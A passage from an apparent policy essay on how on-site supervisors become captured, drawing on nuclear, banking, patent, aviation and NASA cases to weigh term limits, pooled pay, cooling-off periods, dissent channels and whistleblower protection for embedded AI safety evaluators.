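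The studies also disagree partly because they measured different things. The number of violations in a report depends heavily on how hard an inspector looks, so it can change quickly. Errors in published accounts depend on the company and the whole audit team as well as the partner, so they may hardly change even when the partner's judgement does. The medical-device study comes closest to measuring judgement directly, because it compared inspectors' conclusions with what happened later. Repeat visits also look worst in that study.

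### The best length of a term

A simple model combines the gain from learning with the loss from familiarity. Suppose a supervisor's skill after t years on site is 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ (tau) sets how long she takes to learn. Her willingness to report what she finds is exp(−λt), where λ (lambda) sets how fast it fades. Her value at any moment is the product of the two, because she reports a problem only if she can see it and still thinks it worth mentioning.

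If τ is six months and λ is 0.2 a year, a supervisor has 63% of her full skill after six months and 86% after a year, while her willingness falls to 82% after a year and 37% after five. Nobody has measured either number for resident supervisors. Jin and Lee's figures imply that an inspector on a second visit reports 12–15% less than a newcomer would, so an 18% fall in the first year isn't absurd, but their drop is per visit, not per year, and comes mainly from inattention.

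Her value is highest after about 14 months, when it reaches 0.72. It would be a mistake to replace her then, because her successor would start at zero. The agency should keep her until her current value has fallen to her average over the whole term. For a term of T years, with μ standing for λ + 1/τ, that average is:

[(1 − exp(−λT))/λ − (1 − exp(−μT))/μ] / T

With six-month terms, the average is about 0.35, because supervisors spend most of their time learning. A supervisor who arrived knowing nothing would average 0.26 over four months, the length of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI. The average peaks near 0.61 with terms of about two and a half years. It is at least 0.60 for any term between two and three years, then falls to 0.54 at five years and 0.47 at seven.

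The best term gets longer if skill takes longer to build:

| Time to learn (τ) | Average value, 6-month term | 2.5-year term | 7-year term | 10-year term | Best term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.39 | about 2.5 years (0.61) |
| 1 year | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.35 | about 3.5 years (0.48) |
| 2 years | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 | about 4.7 years (0.36) |

As a rough guide, a term loses about τ/T to learning and λT/2 to fading willingness, and the total is smallest when T is the square root of 2τ/λ. A job that takes four times as long to learn therefore needs a term only about twice as long. With τ still at six months, the best term rises from two and a half years to about three and a half if willingness fades half as fast, and if willingness doesn't fade at all, rotation wastes skill without any benefit.

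The American audit data may not show that willingness to report lasts, because a supervisor's growing skill can hide its decline. In the model, with τ at two years and λ at 0.2, her value is 0.32 at the end of her first year and 0.34 at the end of her fifth, even though her willingness has dropped by more than half over those four years. Her value rises and falls in between, so a researcher looking for a steady trend might find none.

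If a newcomer could spend three months learning alongside her predecessor before taking over, the best average in the first row would rise from 0.61 to 0.69, and the best term would shorten to about 1.8 years. The agency would have to pay two people for those three months. This assumes that she learns how the systems work without also learning to dismiss the problems her predecessor had stopped worrying about, but the doubts about Chinese auditors' ties suggest that she may learn both.

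The model also assumes that every new supervisor arrives fully willing to report problems. That would not have been true at Davis-Besse, where much of the industry shared the inspectors' mistake, or at the Fed when its leaders wanted lighter supervision. Rotation would not have fixed either case, because it can only undo a change that happened to one person at one site.

Accounting for empty posts makes the NRC's decision look more reasonable. In the first row, extending terms from seven to ten years lowers the average from 0.47 to 0.39, a loss of about 18%. The longer term would still be better if the shorter one left posts empty more than 18% of the time and the longer one filled them all. Seven of the NRC's resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, which the agency called an improvement, so shortages were real but probably averaged less than 18%. However, the calculation exaggerates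 the loss from longer terms, because ten years is a maximum and many inspectors will leave sooner.

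## Does it matter who chooses, pays and later hires the supervisor?

Moving an evaluator to another company every few years does little for her independence if each company can choose her, pay her and offer her a job. This dependence can lead a supervisor to favour a firm deliberately, but it can also bias one who is trying to be impartial. In the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, imagining an employer was enough to sway auditors, and agents on a fixed fee were about as biased as those who shared in the gains. A fixed fee may therefore not be enough to prevent bias if the firm is still the client.

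An evaluator who takes no fee still needs the company to let her back in next year. That may affect her judgment even if she never decides to be lenient. She may want one more test before reporting a doubtful finding that the company would dislike, but not before reporting a doubtful one that it would welcome.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying overseers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to commission a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants paid only about 24,000 on average (roughly $480), so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Auditors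 filed false reports even though the rules already made audit firms leave a plant after three years and firms could lose their certification for false reporting.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 carried on as before. At the other 233, the researchers picked the auditor at random and the plant had to accept the choice. A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least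 accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the control plants, which showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found only 41% within it. Auditors had reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

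Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new system cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from attracting more honest auditors.

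Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the average reduction depends on a few very dirty control plants. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped readings at the 99th percentile, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

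Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was fabrication. An auditor who writes down a reading she never took knows what she is doing, and a firm that reports honestly at one plant and dishonestly at another can evidently still tell honest reports from false ones. So the experiment is strong evidence about material capture but only indirect evidence about cognitive capture. The new system may also help a sincere auditor, since it changes whom she works for, but the experiment didn't test that.

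#### Why the parts can't be separated

Every plant under the new system got all the changes together, and the sample was too small to test each change alone. Even a larger trial might not have found a fixed effect for each change, because each one affects how well the others work.

Suppose a false report has a 20% chance of being exposed by a back-check. Honesty is then more profitable for the auditor only if the loss from exposure is more than five times the gain from the false report. If a lenient report would keep a client worth 10,000 rupees in profit, the loss must exceed 50,000 rupees. Under random assignment, a lenient report can't secure the client. If the plant can then offer only a 2,000-rupee bribe, a loss of just over 10,000 rupees is enough.

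A higher fee raises L, because an auditor has more to lose if the regulator drops her. But without back-checks, she could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings with almost no risk of exposure. Duflo and colleagues make nearly the same argument, and doubt that higher pay alone would have changed much.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the other parts of the new system, so its effect can be roughly separated from theirs. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the bonus began. Because all the auditors under the new system became eligible at once, something else that changed between the two years could explain some of the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks work by themselves. Audit firms reported more accurately on control plants if the colleges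 had recently re-measured one of the plants they audited.

### Paying supervisors from a pool

In a pooled system, firms pay into a fund, and somebody else chooses the supervisor and pays her from it. A firm that dislikes a finding can no longer cut her income or look for someone more agreeable. But the pool in the Gujarat experiment contained money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether firms would try to influence a fund they paid for themselves.

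AI companies might still influence evaluators through a shared fund if payment were voluntary. If five companies contributed equally, an evaluator who angered one of them would risk losing a fifth of the budget, which is much better than risking all of it but still a reason to be careful. A compulsory levy would remove that threat unless companies had some other way out. American national banks, for example, pay fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), but a bank that dislikes its supervision can switch to a state charter and take most of its fees elsewhere.

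Pooled payment for auditors is rare. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. AI law is starting to follow the same pattern. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. Developers therefore choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did.

A pool also can't guarantee access. Plants under the new system in Gujarat had to use the auditor the researchers picked, whereas an AI company can decline to renew an embedded evaluator's access no matter who pays her. Frequent random reassignment would also be wasteful when a supervisor needs months to learn the firm's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex settings such as financial audits.

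### Do later jobs buy leniency?

Patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office often leave for law firms that file patent applications and pay much better. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms. The patents they granted to these employers received 21–27% fewer citations, a sign that the inventions were weaker.

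The evidence suggests that examiners favoured future employers because they wanted jobs, not just because they admired the firms' work. Examiners who left were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, where they might equally have found work. They favoured firms near the university they had attended, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. The favour towards future employers was also weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners, whereas admiration should not depend on hiring.

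The prospect of a job therefore seems to have influenced these decisions. This could have happened without a deal, and the examiners may not have known they were being generous. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that tacit understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found a similar pattern among credit analysts, who rate how likely companies are to repay their debts. Measured against other agencies' ratings, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but not those of other companies they rated. The effect was modest, and Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Employers may also prefer to hire analysts who already think well of them, as Lourie, a researcher who studied analysts' forecasts, suggested to Chicago Booth Review.

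#### Evidence that outside jobs reward skill

Firms may also want to hire people who are good at their work. If so, the hope of a job would make a supervisor more careful. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who rated 24,406 complex securities between 2000 and 2009. She measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 78% more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank that issued such securities. Accuracy also improved by 38–44% when an analyst's chance of such a move rose by one standard deviation.

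But Kempf found signs of favouritism in the same data. Rating one bank's securities generously made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, though generous rating in general did not improve an analyst's prospects. According to ProMarket, analysts also rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. This fits a theory the researchers call "regulatory schooling", in which regulators gain by learning complicated rules that banks will later pay them to explain. That could give regulators a reason to make rules needlessly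 complicated, but not to be lenient. The researchers call their test somewhat naïve, and it can't rule out favours to particular banks, because strict enforcement across a state could hide one examiner's leniency towards the bank she hoped to join.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A supervisor with many possible employers gains from a reputation for skill, while one who wants a job at a particular firm has a reason to please that firm. The first case offers less reassurance in AI, where only a few companies work at the frontier and an evaluator's most likely future employers may include the one she is assessing.

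A supervisor's past jobs can matter too. Texas McCombs' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes a study of staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who review companies' financial reports. Teams that included someone who had worked for the company's audit firm flagged errors 16–19% of the time, compared with 32% for other teams. The SEC seems to keep new reviewers away from their old firm's clients only for their first year. It did not assign reviewers at random, so the teams may have faced different kinds of accounts. Still, loyalty to a former employer could explain the gap, even if the reviewer never wanted to go back.

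The result is also a reason not to rely on colleagues to correct one person's bias. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, describe the SEC's work as highly collaborative, with several levels of review, and therefore look for the risk of capture mainly among its division leaders. Patent examiners decide far more on their own, since their supervisors tend to approve their decisions with little scrutiny, which may help explain why future employers had such a visible effect on patents.

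### Cooling-off periods

Congress created a cooling-off period for senior bank examiners in 2004, after the official in charge of examining Riggs Bank went to work there. The rule, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), covers anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner, with continuing and broad responsibility for it, for at least two months of her last year in government. For one year after leaving, she may not accept pay from that bank or its parent company as an employee, officer, director or consultant. A breach can lead to a fine or a ban from banking for up to five years. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended its restrictions to more of its senior supervisors.

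The rule doesn't stop an examiner from joining a rival bank, and it doesn't cover junior members of a resident team. It may not reduce the temptation much either. If a job at the bank would pay an examiner $100,000 a year more for the ten years before she retires, a year's wait reduces the gain from $1 million to $900,000. She loses more if the bank won't keep the job open.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of this rule on examiners' judgements. The nearest evidence concerns a different one-year restriction, which lets senior federal officials take a new job but stops them from contacting their old agency on the new employer's behalf. It applies only to officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found that many officials kept their pay just below it. In the agencies where this was common, an estimated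 49% of staff responded to the incentive, giving up about $6,400 each. *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching) found that congressional staff who faced a similar rule also kept their pay just below the threshold.

The restriction did seem to affect officials who couldn't avoid it. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and when the exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions, which suggests that the hope of outside work had been holding them back. But when Kalmenovitz and colleagues modelled a two-year ban, it reduced leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%, partly because officials could still avoid the threshold. The bank examiners' rule depends on an examiner's duties rather than her salary, so she could not escape it by turning down a pay rise.

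Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated, according to PBS. Such a ban would remove most of the temptation, but it could also discourage good people from becoming supervisors. Retention is already a problem. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Kempf thinks a ban limited to firms an analyst has recently rated would do less to weaken the incentive to work hard than a broad one. The examiners' rule is already this narrow, and it seems the better model for AI evaluators, perhaps with a longer waiting period.

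Charnock and colleagues also mention contractual cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, but as protection for companies' secrets. A clause written for that purpose might bar an evaluator from joining a competitor but still let her join the company she had assessed, which is the move that matters for capture. A cooling-off period also wouldn't stop her from coming to think like the company's staff while she worked there.

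### Boeing's delegates

An overseer depends most on a firm when it employs her. For decades, the FAA has let manufacturers' engineers carry out some safety approvals on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of these engineers inside the company. Boeing selected them, paid them and decided on their promotions, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. A US House committee reported in 2020 that delegates had known of several problems with the aircraft and had not told the FAA. One problem was that a cockpit alert meant to show when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived undue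 pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

A delegate who keeps quiet because she fears for her job may still see the danger, so the survey is better evidence of material pressure than of cognitive capture. Delegates may also have sincerely thought the broken alert unimportant. Boeing's review had concluded that the lack of a working alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. A delegate who agreed could have weighed the evidence herself or just adopted her colleagues' opinion.

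The fact that Boeing paid the delegates doesn't explain everything that went wrong. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and that deception could have misled even a fully independent inspector. Flying also became much safer over the many years in which the FAA delegated work, and the agency would struggle to hire enough engineers to replace the delegates.

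A law passed in 2020 gave the FAA a say in who becomes a delegate and prohibited companies from interfering with delegates' work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had made its delegates more independent, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. By then the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 Max and 787 aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. If the FAA published what each group found, outsiders could compare company-paid and government inspectors on the same production lines, much as economists compared state and federal examiners at the same banks.

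## Do escalation channels and protection for dissenters work?

A supervisor who thinks a firm is taking too great a risk may have to persuade her own superiors as well as the firm. An escalation channel gives her a defined route to someone with power to act. Dissent protection lets her record her disagreement and forbids punishing her for it. An organisation can offer one of these without the others. An inspector may be free to speak to the top official but have no record made of what she said, or she may get her objection on file and lose her job over it. In the FAA office that oversaw Southwest Airlines, two inspectors objected to their supervisor's leniency, but the normal route for raising concerns went through him, so they had to go around him.

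### The NRC's two procedures

The NRC gives its staff one formal way to disagree before it settles a question and another afterwards.

The non-concurrence process lets NRC staff object to a draft document, which those who write or review it normally sign to show that they agree. Under the NRC (2020) directive, an inspector who disagrees should first talk to her supervisor. If that fails, she tells her supervisor and the manager who will sign the document, and normally has five working days to fill in a form with her reasons, the effect on the agency's mission and a proposed alternative. Her supervisor adds comments, and a programme manager may bring the two sides together to seek a quick settlement. If they don't reach one, a senior manager above the signer reviews the case before the NRC issues the document. The inspector may still refuse to agree, and the form then stays on file with the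 document.

Once the NRC has adopted a position, an inspector can file a differing professional opinion. The programme manager checks that the subject qualifies, and the NRC consults the inspector about setting up a panel. The panel, made up of NRC experts who had no part in the original decision, reports to an office director or regional administrator, who decides and must explain the decision. The inspector can appeal to the agency's top staff official. The NRC (2023) directive set goals of 135 working days for the decision and 77 for the appeal. Contractors may file an opinion but can't appeal or use the non-concurrence process.

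In March 2026 the NRC cut these times. It now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11–15 working days, down from 59, and a differing professional opinion in 11–21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Two trials of the new non-concurrence process took 7.5 days on average. Congress had told the agency to keep any delay proportionate to an objection's importance for safety. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended "off-ramps" for settling disputes without escalating them.

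Faster answers probably help dissenters too, since a plant may run for a long time while its inspector waits for a decision. But the NRC now also ranks each objection by safety significance and spends less effort on those it ranks low. An inspector often objects because she thinks the agency has misjudged how dangerous something is. Before 2002, the NRC might well have given a low rank to a dissent about boric acid at Davis-Besse.

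### How often dissent changes a decision

NRC staff rarely use either procedure. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that they do so about ten times a year or fewer, while the NRC makes thousands of decisions. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, of which the agency had decided 24.

No one seems to have published how often an objection changes the result. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed both procedures for the NRC and collected more than 400 concerns about them. The agency's tracking systems confirmed the concerns about delay but had no data to confirm the others. Most people Harrison asked agreed that the NRC should keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff would still get a formal hearing. That is a reasonable argument for a right to be heard, but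 it doesn't show how many mistakes the procedures catch.

The low number of filings doesn't show whether these channels work either. A manager who knows that an inspector could file a formal objection has more reason to listen to her informally, and a dispute resolved that way leaves no record. Harrison points out that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

A recorded objection can also inform people other than the manager who rejected it. When NRC staff sent the commissioners a paper proposing changes to routine reactor inspections, they disclosed a non-concurrence on one part of the plan, the NRC's method of screening out minor findings. The commissioners could then weigh an argument that a consensus draft would have left out.

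### Fear of using the procedures

The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a study by the agency's enforcement office of reprisal against staff who raised concerns. The share of employees who thought it safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. But in 2015 about a third of staff believed that using either procedure for raising concerns harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know. About 62% said they would be willing to use one, and about 15% said they would not. Of those who would not, 82%, or roughly one in eight of all employees, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

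Government Executive (2014) reported a survey in which 25% of staff who had formally objected said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

Proving that managers punished anyone is much harder. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general looked into complaints that managers had given people lower ratings for filing non-concurrences. Several filers had received lower ratings in the next period, but he could not show that the objection was the cause. The enforcement office found only about five reports of reprisal in three years. Reprisal may have been rare, or people who feared punishment for dissenting may also have feared punishment for reporting reprisal. The study concluded that its data did not prove reprisal was pervasive.

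Dave Lochbaum, a long-standing critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reads the evidence more harshly in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). He obtained a page that the agency had partly blacked out before releasing the study. It shows that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum acknowledges that the percentages could come from a single respondent. His more persuasive point is that the NRC has intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers were afraid to raise safety concerns than at the agency itself.

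Rumours about how dissenters are treated affect an inspector's decision to file about as much as the facts do. One in five NRC employees had heard within the past year of someone who got a negative reaction after expressing a differing view. Because so few people file, one such story can reach far more employees than ever use the procedures.

### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the top Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) official on site at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, for five years, according to Power Magazine. In late 2008 the plant's operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, told the NRC about a newly discovered fault just offshore, the Shoreline Fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* reports that Peck's job included working out what the fault meant for the plant's safety.

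In 2011 the company reported that three nearby faults could shake the ground much harder than the earthquake used to set the plant's basic design limit. The NRC and the company thought the plant would withstand the shaking, partly because engineers had already assessed it against a larger fault. Peck thought they were applying the wrong test. In the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion*, he argued that the staff's response did not follow the agency's rules or the plant's licence. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* records that he noted no immediate or significant safety problem. But he believed a plant running outside its design limits has lost some of its safety margin, and he wanted it shut until the NRC had resolved the question.

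Peck used both procedures. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in 2013. New Times dates the second filing to 19 July, but Friends of the Earth's *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) puts it in June. A review panel ruled against him, and in September 2014 the NRC dismissed his objection for good. The NRC wrote in its report that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method" for the new information, as quoted in the Santa Barbara Independent. In *How the NRC got it wrong on Diablo Canyon* (2014), Peck wrote that the agency had carefully considered his recommendations.

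After five years at one plant, Peck still did not see its risks as the operator did. Under the procedures, experts examined his argument and answered it in writing, and the NRC sent his non-concurrence to Congress. By the time of the ruling he was training other NRC staff, so he had not lost his career there.

But the process took more than a year, and the plant ran throughout. The panel had no part in the original decision, but its members were NRC experts judging the NRC's reading of its own rules. Peck may have been wrong about the licence, but a panel that shared the agency's assumptions could have reached the same verdict even if he was right.

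### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked on compliance at large banks, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as part of its on-site team at Goldman Sachs. She examined how the bank handled conflicts of interest. In one deal under scrutiny, Goldman had advised El Paso, an energy company, on its sale to Kinder Morgan while owning a large stake in Kinder Morgan.

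Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met the Fed's guidance. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at the bank, thought Goldman had a policy but that it needed work. He pressed her to change her finding and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months in the job.

She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in September 2014. In one, Silva calls a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The examiners asked Goldman about the deal, but it went ahead. Afterwards, one examiner suggested assuring Goldman that their questions were not necessarily criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such deals. This may have been tact rather than sympathy with Goldman.

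The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. The recordings can't settle that dispute, because Segarra chose what to record, journalists chose what to broadcast, and an experienced examiner can reasonably think a newcomer's finding too blunt. But the recordings do support what Beim and McCurdy had heard three years earlier, that the office valued consensus and was reluctant to press banks.

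In October 2013 Segarra sued under a federal law that protects bank regulators' staff who report a possible violation of a law or regulation. A judge dismissed the case the following April because the guidance Goldman had allegedly failed to meet was advisory, so Segarra had not reported such a violation. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided whether she had been right about Goldman or why she had lost her job.

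A resident supervisor can therefore lose her legal protection by doing work that rules don't cover, which is much of the job in AI. An NRC inspector in Segarra's position could at least have taken a disputed finding to a panel.

The Fed's inspector general later examined how freely staff who supervised large banks shared their views. He reported in 2016 that their willingness varied between regional Fed banks, and even between teams at the same one, and depended heavily on how managers behaved. This is hard to fix with a written procedure, because teams under the same rules can differ so much.

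### NASA's technical authority

In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing at launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers cancelled the request. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email warning of grave hazards but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

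Rocha could talk to colleagues and managers, but they answered to people responsible for keeping the shuttle programme on schedule. The accident board therefore recommended a technical authority with separate funding, no responsibility for schedules or costs, and the sole power to waive technical requirements. NASA set one up and later reorganised it, but a project manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement still needs the agreement of an engineer in a separate line of command. If they disagree, they can escalate the dispute through both lines, up to NASA's head.

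NASA puts the burden on the person who wants to take the risk. A NASA manager has to get consent, whereas an NRC inspector has to object. An engineer who withholds consent draws less attention than one who files a dissent. NASA also accepts anonymous dissent and has an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps settle disputes. Harrison recommended an ombudsman for the NRC as well.

In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely. A launch with a 5% chance of disaster will usually succeed, so the safe return doesn't prove Griffin right. But this time the person who could stop the launch heard the objections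 beforehand and took responsibility for rejecting them.

No study has isolated the effect of the technical authority on NASA's safety record, and too few shuttles flew after Columbia to judge the effect from that record alone. An AI company could give an embedded evaluator a similar power by requiring her consent before relaxing a safety control. That would go well beyond the right to examine and publish.

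### When nobody disagrees

Every procedure described so far depends on somebody noticing a problem. The inspectors at Davis-Besse did not see the rust and the boric acid as a problem, so they filed no dissent. The evaluator in the earlier example, who had come to rate a hole in the monitoring software "known and managed", would not file one either.

Suppose an AI company has ten serious flaws, its evaluator has come to regard six of them as tolerable, and fear of reprisal keeps her from reporting two of the other four. With perfect protection she would report all four, but she still would not report the six she considers tolerable, which are the ones cognitive capture affects. Even NASA's rule that a manager needs an engineer's consent would not help if the engineer had adopted the manager's view, because she would consent.

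A year without dissent is therefore as ambiguous as a fall in disputed ratings. Anyone who judged evaluators' independence by the absence of complaints would rate the most captured team highest.

Dissent rights can still help indirectly against capture because, as the Southwest case showed, people in the same office don't all change at the same rate. A recent arrival on an evaluation team may see a danger that her colleagues have got used to, and a right to record her view stops them from simply outvoting her. This works best if she writes down her judgement before she hears theirs.

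### Does the law protect an embedded evaluator?

An embedded evaluator works for another organisation, so the AI company can't dismiss her, but it can end her access, decline to renew the arrangement or sue her for revealing secrets. Her employer may also want to keep her quiet so that the company will let the rest of the team stay. She therefore needs protection from both organisations, while most whistleblower laws deal with the relationship between a worker and her employer.

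California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier AI models from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act partly closes the gap that defeated Segarra. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that her company has ignored its framework is reporting a breach of the law.

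But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Early versions of the bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. An evaluator employed by METR or Apollo Research does very similar work alongside these employees without the same protection. She can use the state's mechanism for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, but this doesn't protect her from losing access. The mechanism is also meant for incidents, and a weakness in a monitoring system may not count as one until something has gone wrong.

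Since 2016, federal law has let any individual disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. This would protect an evaluator from a trade-secret claim but not from exclusion, and it again applies only if she suspects a violation.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report a serious danger to public safety from AI even if nobody has broken a law, and it would cover independent contractors as well as employees. It might still not cover an embedded evaluator, because the company usually contracts with her organisation rather than with her. A government evaluator, as proposed in the SAFE AI Act, would presumably have the same protection as other federal employees, but that protection has gaps too. In 2017 the NRC removed references to one whistleblower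 law from its staff training because it was unclear whether the law covered the agency's own employees.

European rules fit an embedded evaluator best. The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed people and the staff of contractors. It prohibits retaliation by cancelling a contract for services, and it also protects organisations connected with the person who reports. It has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, but it covers only breaches of EU law, not every danger an evaluator might find. National laws put the directive into effect, and it is doubtful how much they would help someone who works in San Francisco for an American nonprofit.

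Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be able to report serious safety concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the AI company or their own organisation. They want assessment agreements to preserve "any applicable whistleblowing rights" and to make exceptions to confidentiality for such reports. In California the exceptions matter more, because an agreement can't preserve rights that evaluators don't have. Until the law changes, the contract would have to create those rights, and the company would have to agree.

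## Does review by people outside the firm correct an on-site team?

In off-site review, colleagues who do not work at the firm examine an on-site team's evidence and conclusions. An evaluator who no longer sees a flaw as dangerous won't file a dissent about it, but a colleague who reads her test results elsewhere might. The back-checks in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements, while off-site reviewers usually accept the measurements and question the judgement. This makes off-site review well suited to detecting cognitive capture, which can change how a supervisor interprets measurements even when they are all accurate.

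Distance alone doesn't make reviewers strict. In the Davis-Besse case, officials at headquarters set aside a shutdown order their own staff had drafted. The IMF's economists worked in Washington and still deferred to rich countries' central banks.

### Forms of outside review

Most simply, colleagues at the supervisor's own organisation reread her files. This is cheap, but they know only what she chose to record.

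The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, assigns each one a standing team that monitors it all year, mostly off-site. When the ECB wants a closer look at something, such as a bank's loans, it sends a separate inspection team for some weeks or months, led by someone from outside the standing team. The standing team then makes sure the bank acts on the findings. A standing team that had grown lenient therefore wouldn't lead the inspection, but it could still let the findings drop.

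Reviewers can also compare several firms at once. In early 2009 American regulators estimated how the 19 largest bank holding companies would fare in the same hypothetical recession, and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. An examiner who knew only one bank would have struggled to tell whether its loss estimates were unusually low. In AI, reviewers could test each company's monitoring software with the same forty forbidden tasks. An evaluator who called six missed tasks "managed" would have to explain why her counterpart at another company called two serious. But a comparison only picks out a firm that differs from the rest, so it can miss a mistake that most firms share. Comparing nuclear plants in 2001 would probably have shown the same relaxed view of boric acid at many of them.

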